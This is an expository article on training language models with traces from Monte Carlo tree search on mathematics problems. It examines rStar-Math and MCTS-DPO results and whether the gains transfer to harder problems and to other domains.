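# Does mathematical reasoning learned from tree search transfer to other domains and harder problems?

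## How tree search turns mathematics problems into training data

Tree search algorithms, made well known by programs that play Go and chess, look for a good sequence of decisions by growing a tree of alternatives and comparing where the branches lead. Researchers have recently applied them to large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, particularly for solving mathematics problems. A search over one problem produces many attempted solutions, right and wrong, along with an estimate of how useful each step was. Training on this record changes the model itself, so it may later solve problems directly that once required a search. It is disputed whether a model trained this way improves only at problems like those it practised on or also at harder problems, altered problems and tasks outside mathematics.

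Mathematics is the usual training domain because a computer can check a final answer against a known one. In their survey of the field, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that search is most effective on tasks that allow this kind of reliable final check. The check is easy to run, but it doesn't show which steps were correct. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or miss it because of a slip in the last line of otherwise nearly flawless work. Tree search can use the result of the final check to score the steps that led to the answer.

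### How the search grows a tree

The language model that proposes solution steps is called the policy. Given a problem and the steps written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the model five times from the same point can therefore produce five different next steps. A step is usually a line or a short paragraph of working, though a related method, critical plan step learning (CPL), searches over plans instead. A complete step-by-step solution is called a trace.

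The simplest way to use such a model is to sample many whole traces and keep those with the right answer. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead stores partial solutions as nodes of a tree, so that traces can share them, and explores branches more if they have led to good outcomes. The method comes from computer Go. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the version used with language models drops the opponent but keeps the four phases of the original.

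Selection starts at the root, which contains only the problem, and moves down the tree one step at a time until it reaches a node with no continuations yet. In the expansion phase, the policy generates several candidate next steps at that node, and the program adds them to the tree. The rollout phase continues from one of these candidates to a final answer. Back-propagation then compares this answer with the known one and updates a running score and a visit count for every step on the path. "Rollout" can also mean one whole pass from the problem to a final answer, as it usually does when a paper reports "16 rollouts per problem".

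The search needs a rule for selecting which step to explore. If it always followed the step with the best record so far, it could permanently abandon a good step after one unlucky rollout, but if it treated all steps alike, it would waste most of its effort on poor ones. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári adapted a solution to the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), adds a bonus to each step's average score that shrinks as the search visits the step more often. They proved that, for decision problems of finite length, the chance of choosing the wrong first action falls to zero as the number of passes grows. Searches with language models stop after a few dozen passes, so the theorem provides little practical assurance for them.

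Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, a system from Microsoft Research Asia, write the rule as

$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}, \qquad Q(s) = \frac{q(s)}{N(s)}$$

Here $N(s)$ counts the visits to step $s$, $N_{\text{parent}}(s)$ counts the visits to the node above it, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. A correct final answer scores +1 and an incorrect one −1, and back-propagation adds that score to the running total $q(s)$ of every step on the path. The Q-value $Q(s)$ is this total divided by the number of visits, so it lies between −1 and 1. If a share $p$ of the rollouts through a step end correctly, its Q-value is $2p-1$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same idea on a different scale, where the average reward of the rollouts from a partial solution estimates the probability of reaching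 a correct answer from there.

### A worked tree

The answer to the problem "How many positive integers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5?" is 46, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and the 6 multiples of 15 appear in both groups. Suppose the policy proposes two possible first steps.

- Step A: "Below 100 there are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of 15."
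- Step B: "Below 100 there are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5."

The search runs three rollouts through each step. From A, two rollouts subtract the overlap and reach 46, and one adds it by mistake and reaches 58. From B, two rollouts add the two counts and stop at 52, and one also subtracts the overlap and reaches 46. With $c = 2$ and six visits to the parent, the bonus is $2\sqrt{\ln 6/3} \approx 1.55$ for both steps.

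| Step | Correct | Wrong | Total $q$ | Visits $N$ | $Q$ | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.88 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1/3 | 1.21 |

The seventh rollout goes through A. If it and the eighth both fail, A's Q-value drops to −1/5, its score falls to 1.09 against 1.33 for B, and the search returns to B. If instead every further rollout through A succeeds, B's slowly growing bonus overtakes A's score only after 17 of them. By default, rStar-Math runs only 16 rollouts per problem, so in practice the search would not return to B.

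Both opening steps are true statements. B has the lower Q-value only because this policy, continuing from B, tends to leave out the overlap. A stronger policy that always included it would give B a Q-value of 1. A Q-value therefore measures how well a particular model does after a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is sound. It is also noisy at this sample size. If one of A's two successful continuations had failed, the steps would have tied.

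### Three kinds of training data from one tree

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model imitates chosen traces. For a problem $x$ and a chosen trace made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token. The tree supplies the traces. Three of the six reach 46. Counting each as two steps, with a Q-value of 1 for a final step that the search visited once and that was correct, the two traces through A average (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 and the trace through B averages 1/3. A rule that keeps the two best correct traces would keep the two through A. The three wrong traces go unused, except in so far as they lowered the Q-values.

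Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use the failures. It trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for pairs that human judges had ranked, and with tree search the Q-values take the judges' place. Here the preferred output $y_w$ is step A and the rejected output $y_l$ is step B. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives to an output $y$ to the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. The loss is

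$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

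The loss depends only on the two ratios. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* that it can therefore reach zero if the rejected output's probability goes to zero, even when the preferred output has become no more likely. A model trained on a pair may thus learn to avoid step B without learning to write step A.

The tree can also provide training data for a verifier, a second model that scores either each step (a process reward model) or only the finished solution (an outcome reward model). Human labels for individual steps are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a process reward model trained on automatically constructed labels, and MCTS produces labels of this kind as a by-product. One way to use them is to train the verifier to predict the Q-values, 1/3 for step A and −1/3 for step B, with the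 squared error as the loss. Another is to use only the ranking of the steps. If $r(\cdot)$ is the verifier's score, the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, which falls as the verifier scores A further above B.

Guan and colleagues chose the ordering approach for their main verifier, which they call a process preference model. They reasoned that Q-values separate good steps from bad ones fairly reliably but are too imprecise for finer distinctions, such as which of several correct steps is best. For each step, they take the two candidates with the highest Q-values as positive examples and the two with the lowest as negative ones. They also require the positive steps to lead to a correct answer and the negative steps to a wrong one. B meets this condition only in part because it had one success in three.

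Once trained, a verifier can score steps on a new problem without being given the answer, so it can guide a search at test time as well as during training. This is why papers in this area often report two kinds of score for what looks like one model, one for the policy answering alone and one for the policy combined with a verifier and a search.

### The rStar-Math recipe

Guan and colleagues began with 747,000 word problems with known final answers, mostly from two public collections, NuminaMath and MetaMath. They took only competition-level problems from NuminaMath. Because these were scarce, they also had OpenAI's GPT-4 write new ones modelled on 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark and 3,600 from a training split of the American AMC and AIME competitions. GPT-4 often produced unsolvable problems or wrong solutions, so Guan and colleagues had it solve each new problem ten times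 and kept only those for which at least three solutions agreed.

The search writes its own solutions, so training does not use the ones that came with the public problems. Each step is a piece of Python code with the reasoning in a comment. The program runs each candidate step together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the candidate if execution fails. A step that runs without error but computes the wrong quantity passes this filter, and only a low Q-value can then count against it.

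At each node the policy proposes eight candidates. A trace can have up to 16 steps, and each problem gets 16 rollouts, with 16 more if none succeeds. The depth and number of rollouts are within the ranges that the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues gives as typical for mathematics (depths of 8 to 20 and 16 to 128 rollouts). From the traces that reach the correct answer to each problem, Guan and colleagues keep the two with the highest average Q-values for SFT. They drop a problem written by GPT-4 if fewer than half of its traces match the supposed answer, since that answer may be wrong.

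The whole procedure runs four times, in rounds:

1. A small model could not yet produce good enough traces, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, ran the search. To save computing time it used eight rollouts and five candidates per step, and even so the work took about two weeks on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Guan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting traces.
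2. The fine-tuned 7B model took over the search. With 16 rollouts per problem the Q-values became reliable enough to train a usable verifier.
3. The verifier joined the search. A new step now starts with the verifier's score instead of zero, and the +1 and −1 results of later rollouts add to it.
4. Problems still unsolved after 16 rollouts received 64 more and, where necessary, 128, with 16 candidates per step.

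A problem enters the training set only when some rollout has solved it, so the rounds also changed the model's training data. Traces covered 60% of the problems in round one and 90% in round four, and coverage of the olympiad-level problems rose from 21% to 81%. After each round, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model on the new traces, so the final model learned directly from the last and hardest set.

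Guan and colleagues describe the method as working "without distillation from superior models", meaning without training on a stronger model's outputs. That description fits rounds two to four, but the first policy was trained on traces from a model more than thirty times its size, and GPT-4 wrote part of the problem set. Guan and colleagues also trained three other small models, which did not generate their own training data. They learned from the traces that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's search produced in round four.

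### The MCTS-DPO recipe

Xie and colleagues' method, called MCTS-DPO after its published code, trains on pairs of steps. It starts from Mistral-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model, after SFT on about 540,000 mathematical and coding problems. It then runs the search on 24,000 problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Xie and colleagues used a separate set of 12,000 questions for commonsense reasoning, taken from the training data of four science and commonsense benchmarks, including ARC. Their scores on those benchmarks therefore reflect training on similar questions and are not direct evidence of transfer from mathematics.

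The selection rule is a relative of UCT called PUCT. It picks the step $a$ from state $s$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\; p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step and $p(a \mid s)$ is the policy's own probability for the step, adjusted for length. The bonus is therefore larger for steps that the model already considers likely, and an unusual but good step gets less of a trial than it would under UCT.

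The rewards also differ from those in rStar-Math. A finished solution still earns +1 or −1, but every state also receives a self-evaluation score. The program shows the model its own partial solution, asks whether the solution is heading in the correct direction, and records the probability that the model gives to "correct". The prompt includes the reference answer, so the self-evaluation is closer to marking with an answer key than to independent judgement. The reward for a step is the change in the combined score from one state to the next. Back-propagation adds the discounted value of the next state, which is an average over the steps available there, weighted by visits. On MATH, where the starting model was weak, Xie and colleagues also ran a version that adds the benchmark's own solution steps to the search.

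From the finished tree the program takes one pair at each depth, the sibling steps with the highest and the lowest Q-values. It then applies a softened form of the DPO loss. With probability weight $\alpha$ the loss treats the pair as if the labels were the wrong way round, where

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N(y_w)/N(y_l) + 1}$$

If the search visits the preferred step nine times and the rejected step three times, $\alpha = 1/4$. In the worked tree above, A and B have three visits each, so $\alpha$ would be 1/2 and the pair would not train the model to favour A over B. The visit counts thus act as a measure of confidence, and pairs with similar counts carry little weight.

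The model is updated after each batch of problems, and the updated model runs the search for the next batch. The training data are therefore always on-policy, or produced by the current version of the model, which Xie and colleagues treat as essential to the method. The trees are much smaller than in rStar-Math. Each step gets five search iterations, the first step has five candidates and later steps have three, and the depth is at most four. Even so, the search took about two minutes per problem, or about 30 days on a single A100 processor for one pass through the arithmetic set. Training usually stopped about 30% of the way through the set, when performance had levelled off.

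### The tests

Studies of these methods and competing methods repeatedly use eight benchmarks. The first four test mathematics, and the other four test entirely or mostly other subjects.

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with separate training and test sets.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for strong high-school students; the 2024 set has 30 problems.
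- OlympiadBench: olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese, of which papers on mathematical reasoning typically use the mathematics part.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists in those subjects wrote.
- HumanEval: short Python programming tasks, which a program marks by running the submitted code on test cases.
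- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 varied tasks, many of them in logic and language, on which earlier language models fell short of the average human rater.
- ARC-C: the harder part of a collection of multiple-choice questions from school science exams.

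## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

A higher benchmark score after training can mean that a model has learned something general, or only that it now handles problems much like its training data. Papers call both "generalisation". The counting problem from the worked tree (how many positive integers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5?) can illustrate four claims that need to be kept apart. Suppose a model has trained on that problem and many others of similar difficulty.

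| Claim: the model improves on | Example of a test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | How many positive integers below 200 are multiples of 4 or of 7? | 70 |
| Harder problems | How many positive integers below 1,000 are multiples of exactly two of 3, 5 and 7? | 114 |
| Altered problems | How many positive integers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both? | 40 |
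| Tasks outside mathematics | A program bills everyone on two customer lists. Why do some customers get two bills? | They are on both lists |

The altered problem differs from the training problem by four words. A model that memorised the answer 46 gets it wrong. So does a model that memorised the recipe "add the two counts and subtract the overlap once", because here the overlap must be subtracted twice. Changing only the numbers would detect the memorised answer but not the memorised recipe.

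A widening gap between scores on original and altered problems suggests memorisation, but a model can still have improved on both. Suppose training raises its score from 50% to 80% on the original problems and from 45% to 65% on altered versions. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, but the model has also gained 20 points on problems whose answers it could not simply recall. Readers need both sets of scores to see this, because the gap alone hides the gain and the original problems alone overstate it.

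### Labels that mislead

Guan and colleagues test rStar-Math on seven benchmarks and label one of them, an English version of the 2023 Gaokao (China's college entrance exam), out-of-domain. The test contains only mathematics, so it does not qualify if out-of-domain means "from a subject or task type absent from the fine-tuning data". It does come from a different exam system, and the training recipe included nothing designed for it, so a gain there is some evidence against overfitting to one famous test. But the gain is similar to those on the other benchmarks. The final policy, answering alone, gains 14.0 points on the Gaokao, compared with 10.9 on a set of college problems and 19.6 on MATH.

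"Harder" is also difficult to define, because it depends on which problems the model trained on. AIME problems are hard for strong students, but rStar-Math trained on olympiad, AMC and AIME problems, and its search eventually solved most of the olympiad-level ones. For that model, a new AIME exam mostly tests new problems of the same kind. For MCTS-DPO, which used the GSM8K and MATH training sets, the same exam would be a real step up in difficulty.

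A problem's difficulty for people can also differ from its difficulty for a model. A student may struggle with a counting problem that has ten thousand cases, while a model that writes its steps in Python can loop through them all. A better measure of difficulty is how often the model itself succeeds. Guan and colleagues label a training problem easy if every rollout reaches the right answer, hard if none does, and medium otherwise. A clean test of the claim about harder problems would involve training a model only on problems it sometimes solves, then testing it on problems it almost never solves. The rStar-Math recipe doesn't provide this test, since each round adds problems that earlier rounds could not solve.

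The boundary between mathematics and other domains is also unclear. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 models on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. It splits the eight into "other reasoning" (coding, graduate science, planning and healthcare exams) and "non-reasoning" (questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting made-up facts, and common sense about time). Because OlympiadBench includes physics, the paper uses only its English mathematics problems. GPQA, the graduate science benchmark, counts as other reasoning, but a physics question in it may mainly require algebra, so a higher score could reflect better algebra without a better understanding of physics.

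Coding is a poor test of transfer for rStar-Math in particular. Its traces are full of Python, so a higher HumanEval score could come from training on code rather than from mathematics. Base models' pretraining data also covers nearly every subject, so "outside mathematics" can only mean outside the fine-tuning data.

### Which part of the system improved

rStar-Math's headline result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH. Guan and colleagues call both figures pass@1, the share of problems answered correctly with one submitted answer. The base model wrote only one solution per problem, but the system that scored 90.0% used search to generate 64 traces per problem and submitted the one a verifier chose.

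Their other experiments make it possible to separate the parts. In the rows with a verifier below, the search produced eight traces per problem.

| Policy | Verifier | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 58.8 | 91.6 |
| Round 1 | None | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| Round 4 | None | 78.4 | 89.7 |
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 75.2 | 90.9 |
| Round 1 | Round 4 | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| Round 4 | Round 4 | 89.4 | 95.0 |

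On MATH, the policy alone improved by 19.6 points, and the search and verifier added 11.0 more. That split depends on the order in which the parts are added, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Without a verifier, the round-four policy beats the round-one policy by 8.8 points. With the round-four verifier, the same change of policy adds only 2.4 points, presumably because a good verifier already rejects many of the mistakes that a better policy would avoid.

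On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the complete system gained 3.4 points, but the policy alone lost 1.9. A reader who saw only the system's score would wrongly conclude that training had made the model itself better at easy arithmetic.

The same caution applies to the result for Phi3-mini, a general model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its score on MATH rose from 41.4% to 86.4% with the help of a 7-billion-parameter verifier that began as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of the mathematical skill is therefore in a larger, specialised model, and measuring what Phi3-mini itself learned requires testing it without the verifier.

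### Choosing the comparison

The usual comparison is with the base model. It fairly measures the effect of the whole training recipe, but it doesn't separate the effect of search from the effects of extra practice, the habit of writing Python, and learning to present an answer in the expected form. Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned the same base model differently to produce Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Without search at test time, it answers 82.6% of MATH and 66.8% of the Gaokao correctly, slightly more than the 78.4% and 65.7% of rStar-Math's policy. Large gains over this base model therefore don't depend on the rStar-Math recipe, but the two recipes differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of search.

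To isolate search as a source of training data, a study should fine-tune the same base model on the same problems, with the same number of correct traces per problem from the same policy, and vary only how the traces are found. Guan and colleagues come fairly close. They sampled traces from the round-three policy without search and kept two correct ones per problem. They made one set by random sampling and another by drawing 32 traces and ranking them with an outcome reward model. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each set and tested it without a verifier.

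| Source of the training traces | MATH (%) | Gaokao (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (base model) | 58.8 | 51.7 |
| NuminaMath's published GPT-4 solutions | 69.6 | 59.5 |
| Round-three policy, random sampling | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Round-three policy, best of 32 samples | 73.4 | 61.7 |
| Round-three policy with search and verifier | 78.4 | 65.7 |

Search looks much less important here than in the comparison with the base model. Taking the best of 32 samples accounts for 14.6 of the 19.6 points gained on MATH, and search added the remaining 5.0. On the Gaokao, search added 4.0 of the 14.0 points gained.

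The lead over the GPT-4 solutions is larger, at 8.8 points on MATH, but that comparison changes which model wrote the traces as well as how they were found. Which model wrote them may matter by itself, since the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, as the key to transfer outside mathematics.

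Even the comparison with 32 samples is biased in two opposite directions. The round-three policy had already learned from search traces in earlier rounds, so the solutions it generates without search still reflect some of the benefit of search. The 5-point difference therefore understates what search contributed over the whole recipe. On the other hand, the search used more computing. If a solution has ten steps, 32 samples require 320 generated steps. Sixteen rollouts with eight candidates at every step could require as many as 1,280, though rollouts that share steps need fewer, and the hardest problems received many more rollouts. With the same computing budget, plain sampling would have solved more problems.

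A control with equal compute would run plain sampling until it had used as much compute as the search. This would show which method makes better use of a compute budget, but not whether search produces better training examples, because one method might solve more problems and so give the model more to learn from. To compare the examples themselves, a study would also have to restrict both training sets to problems that both methods solved.

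Comparisons should also account for how many solutions each system can choose from at test time. Guan and colleagues compare rStar-Math with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of Qwen's answers. With the same number of solutions to choose from, rStar-Math scores 89.4% on MATH and the Qwen system 88.4%. rStar-Math leads the base model, which doesn't choose among several answers, by 30.6 points. On the Gaokao, it leads the Qwen system by 5.4 points.

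### The Transferability Index

For tasks outside mathematics, researchers also need a way to combine scores on very different tests. Huan and colleagues propose a measure called the Transferability Index. For a group $g$ of $n$ benchmarks, they first calculate the average relative gain over the base model:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_i}{b_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $b_i$ is the base model's score on benchmark $i$ and $s_i$ is the trained model's score. The index divides the gain in a group outside mathematics by the gain in mathematics:

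$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other}}}{G_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

If a model's scores rise by an average of 50% in mathematics and 10% in other reasoning, its index for other reasoning is 20. Huan and colleagues count any index above zero as positive transfer.

They applied the index to three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that they had trained on mathematics alone, without tree search. Two learned by SFT from a larger model's solutions, one from solutions with a long passage of preliminary reasoning ("think") and the other from solutions without it ("no-think"). The third learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewarded its own attempts when they reached the right answer. For other reasoning, the no-think model's index is 741.5, about ten times that of either other model.

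| Benchmark | Base (%) | No-think SFT (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | +23% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 13.0 | +40% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | +28% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 22.7 | −19% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | +14% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 23.5 | −21% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | +548% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 35.0 | −7% |

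The average relative gain is 18.0% on the four mathematics benchmarks and 133.5% on the other four. Dividing 133.5 by 18.0 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 742. This high index depends on ACPBench. Without it, the average gain on the remaining three non-mathematics benchmarks is −4.5% and the index is about −25, which would make the model a mild failure rather than an extraordinary success.

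The ACPBench gain may have little to do with planning. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7%, which is below chance even with nine options per question. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an older model half the size, scored 26.8%. Qwen3-14B-Base probably often failed to give its answer in a form the marking program could read. All three trained versions scored between 65% and 70%, so they may mainly have learned to answer in the right format.

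A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. The think and no-think models have almost the same average relative gain in other reasoning, 135% and 134%. The think model's index is much lower because its average gain in mathematics, 157%, is far larger than the no-think model's.

| Model | Published index | Recomputed index | Index without ACPBench | Average change without ACPBench (points) |
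|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-think SFT | 741.5 | 742 | −25 | −0.9 |
| Think SFT | 68.6 | 86 | −1 | +0.9 |
| RL | 79.6 | 84 | 15 | +9.5 |

For two of the models, the published index does not match the one calculated from the published scores. The error does not come from the gains in mathematics, because the same gains reproduce all three indices for non-reasoning tasks to within rounding. The think model's published index of 68.6 is identical to its ACPBench score, which suggests a copying error. Recalculating the indices moves RL from ahead of the think model to very slightly behind it. RL regains its lead if ACPBench is left out or if the comparison is made in percentage points.

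The formula cannot be used when a base score is zero, because the relative gain is then undefined. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base scored zero on both AIME tests, and its published indices after RL match the formula only if those two tests are left out of the mathematics average. On the four non-reasoning tests, the model's average score fell slightly in percentage points, yet its index is 104.5, which would indicate strong transfer. Two of the four scores fell, and the other two rose by one point each, from 0.3% to 1.3% and from 1.1% to 2.1%, which the formula counts as gains of 333% and 91%.

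## Results on harder competition problems

The policy's scores without the verifier and search are the clearest measure of what the model itself learned from rStar-Math. Guan and colleagues give these scores for all four models they fine-tuned on the final round of traces. Each cell below shows the percentage of problems solved before and after fine-tuning. AMC 2023 comes from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose top scorers qualify for the AIME.

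| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 → 78.4 | 0.0 → 26.7 | 22.5 → 47.5 | 21.8 → 47.1 | 91.6 → 89.7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 53.4 → 73.8 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 25.0 → 45.0 | 17.3 → 43.9 | 80.4 → 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.2 → 74.8 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 22.5 → 47.5 | 16.7 → 42.5 | 74.6 → 83.1 |
| Phi3-mini (3.8B) | 41.4 → 68.0 | 3.3 → 10.0 | 7.5 → 37.5 | 12.3 → 36.6 | 85.7 → 87.9 |

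On the AIME's 30 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving none to eight, and the other models each solved two to four more than before. The gains were more consistent on OlympiadBench, a much larger benchmark, where every model improved by 24 to 27 points. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B got worse at GSM8K, where it had the highest starting score.

Phi3-mini, the only general-purpose model in the table, gained 45.0 points on MATH with the verifier and search, and 26.6 of those points came from improvement in the model itself. Because it learned from another model's traces, this improvement is closer to distillation than to self-improvement.

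The gains over the base models may be exaggerated, because other researchers have measured much higher starting scores. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured 66.7% on MATH, 44.1% on AMC 2023 and 30.7% on OlympiadBench for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They averaged over 32 sampled answers per problem, whereas Guan and colleagues used a single answer, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain a 22-point gap on AMC, so the prompt wording or the grading probably matters too. Measured from Wu and colleagues' starting scores, the fine-tuned 1.5B policy gains about 8 points on MATH instead of 24, 3 on AMC instead of 25, and 12 on OlympiadBench instead of 26. These figures are rough because they mix two test procedures, but they suggest that much of the original gain came from learning to present answers in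 the expected form.

The Qwen team's own fine-tuned versions of the three Qwen models provide a stricter comparison, and the results are mixed. rStar-Math's policies lead on OlympiadBench by 4 to 6 points in all three cases, but trail on AMC by 12.5 to 17.5 points. On the AIME, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy leads by 26.7% to 6.0%, and the other two lead by a single problem. A general advantage on hard problems should have appeared on the AMC as well. Guan and colleagues point out that their 7B policy does better with many attempts. With 64 sampled solutions per problem, it finds at least one correct solution about as often as Qwen's version on MATH, and considerably more often on the other benchmarks.

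Later models have surpassed all these scores. By late 2025, Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.7% of AIME 2024 problems without search at test time, twice the score of rStar-Math's 7B policy. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal-level result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a much harder contest. rStar-Math's experiments remain useful because they separate the effect of search traces from the effects of other training data.

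### What the search traces added

The comparison between search and plain sampling looks different on competition problems than it did on MATH and the Gaokao. The table also includes the scores of the round-three policy, which generated the solutions in all three training sets.

| Model | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-three policy | 75.8 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
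| Trained on its random samples | 72.4 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| Trained on its best of 32 samples | 73.4 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 44.7 |
| Trained on its search traces | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 |

Search traces doubled the AIME score, from four problems with the best of 32 samples to eight. They made no difference on AMC and added 2.4 points on OlympiadBench, about a tenth of the 25.3 points that the final policy gained there over the base model. The AIME gain is the most striking but amounts to only four problems, so the OlympiadBench result is probably a better guide to the typical benefit.

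The comparison with the round-three policy is more favourable to search. A model trained on that policy's plain samples was mostly no better than the policy itself, and it was worse on MATH. Only the model trained on search traces clearly outperformed the policy that generated its training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves in the same way. Search makes its policy a somewhat stronger player, and training on that player's moves improves the policy.

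The final policy also outscored the 236-billion-parameter model that generated the first round of traces, by 26.7% to 13.3% on the AIME and 47.1% to 37.6% on OlympiadBench. It therefore did more than imitate that model, although the larger model still scored ten points higher on AMC and five points higher on GSM8K.

These results don't show why search traces work better. The traces may contain sounder steps, as Guan and colleagues argue, or the search may have solved more of the hard training problems because it had a larger computing budget. A model trained on more AIME-style problems would probably do better on the AIME even if the individual solutions were no better written.

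### Whether the tests exceeded the training difficulty

rStar-Math trained on olympiad and AIME-style problems, so these tests were not clearly harder than its training set. The next table shows, for each round, the share of olympiad-level training problems that the search solved and the scores of the policy trained on the resulting traces.

| Round | Olympiad-level training problems solved (%) | Policy on AIME 2024 (%) | Policy on OlympiadBench (%) |
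|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 3.3 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 80.6 | 26.7 | 47.1 |

The test scores rose as the training set included more hard problems. The model may have learned from hard examples to solve new problems of similar difficulty, so the rise is little evidence that it applied what it learned from easier problems to harder ones.

The rise from 21% to 81% does not measure the policy's skill alone, because the search also became larger in rounds two and four. In round two, the share more than doubled even though a 7B model had replaced the 236B one.

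Round one is the closest test of whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones. Its training set contained only about a fifth of the olympiad-level problems, presumably the easier ones. The policy still improved by 12.9 points on OlympiadBench, about half of its eventual gain, but solved only one AIME problem. Even this is weak evidence of transfer to harder problems, because the much larger model generated that round's traces and the base score may be too low.

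### Training on short problems and testing on long ones

A cleaner experiment fixes the difficulty of the training problems in advance. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) did this with iGSM, a program that generates artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in the animals of a marsh. The program records how many operations each problem needs and which quantities each step should use. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, so longer problems were new to the models. The study did not use tree search.

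The standard model answered 98.8% of problems correctly at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23. A model trained to give only the answer scored about 18% at both 20 and 23 operations, little better than the 15% it could get by always answering zero. Learning from worked solutions therefore carried over to longer problems, but the benefit shrank quickly.

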